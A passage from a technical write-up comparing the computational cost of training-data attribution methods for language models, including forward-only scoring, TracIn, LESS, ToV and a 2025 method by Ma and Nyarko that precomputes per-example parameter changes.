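The last figure includes the dot products. For texts of 1,000 tokens, a thousand dot products of full gradients take about as much computation as one forward pass, and compressed gradients take far less. The break-even point is therefore two validation sets. Taking steps in both directions takes even more computation, $2QN$ forward passes, because it doesn't use the original losses. Berdoz and colleagues acknowledge that two passes over the corpus for every query are impractical for industrial models.

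Even for one validation set, the best gradient methods need less than $3N$. Skipping the batch gradient reduces the compute to about $2N$ plus the factored dot products. For one validation text of 512 tokens and the layer size used earlier, the dot products add about a quarter of a forward pass, bringing the total to roughly $2.25N$.

Actual running times can differ much more. In the leakage test, Forward-INF was 40 times as fast as TracIn with one checkpoint, although the count of operations predicts a factor of 1.5. Jain and colleagues timed ToV and LESS on the same machine:

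| Task | LESS | ToV |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | 4 h 5 min, 4.9 GB | 2 h 3 min, 1.84 GB |
| Finding names | 46 min, 4.1 GB | 8 min, 0.24 GB |

Here too, the number of operations explains little of the difference. With LoRA, a backward pass can skip the gradients of the frozen weights, so computing a gradient takes closer to 2 units than 3, and the two methods should need about the same amount of computation. The rest of the difference probably comes from handling per-example gradients inefficiently, and from projecting and saving them.

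Forward passes avoid these problems without special code. They also need much less working memory, which allows larger minibatches. Any software that can train a model and report token probabilities is sufficient. For someone with one target task and no attribution library, that convenience may matter more than the reduction in arithmetic.

### Moving the work to the training side

*Scalable Data Attribution via Forward-Only Test-Time Inference* (Ma and Nyarko, 2025) takes the reverse approach for a model that answers millions of queries. Its method does the heavy computation once for each training example, so that a new query needs only forward passes.

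The method continues training the finished model for $T$ steps, once with slightly more weight on the training example $x$ and once with slightly less, and saves both changes in the parameters. To score $x$ for a query $z$, it runs $z$ through the two altered models and compares the outputs. With $T = 1$, this estimates the plain gradient dot product. As $T$ grows, the estimate approaches an influence function, provided a small constant added to the curvature keeps the updates stable.

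Ma and Nyarko tested this on MNIST with a network of 110,000 parameters. Accuracy improved quickly up to about 200 steps and then levelled off, and with the largest learning rate it eventually declined. The predicted outputs had a correlation of 0.49 with those of models retrained on random subsets of the data. For the effects of removing single examples, the correlation was only 0.022, which is close to zero, though Ma and Nyarko describe both results as equal to or better than those of the best existing methods.

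This method looks difficult to scale up. Each saved change is as large as the model, so a seven-billion-parameter model would need 14 GB per training example, even with a variant that saves only one of the two changes. A query would also need two forward passes for every training example, each pass using different weights, so the program couldn't batch them in the usual way.

Scoring with forward passes only makes more sense for a few large sources. Ma and Nyarko mention paying publishers according to how much their texts contribute to a model's answers. With twelve publishers and one saved change for each publisher's whole collection, the changes would take 168 GB, and each query would need 24 forward passes. But the dot products of the query's gradient with the twelve saved changes would give the same scores to first order, and computing that gradient takes only as much compute as three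 forward passes. Avoiding the gradient is worthwhile only if the system serving the model cannot run backward passes.
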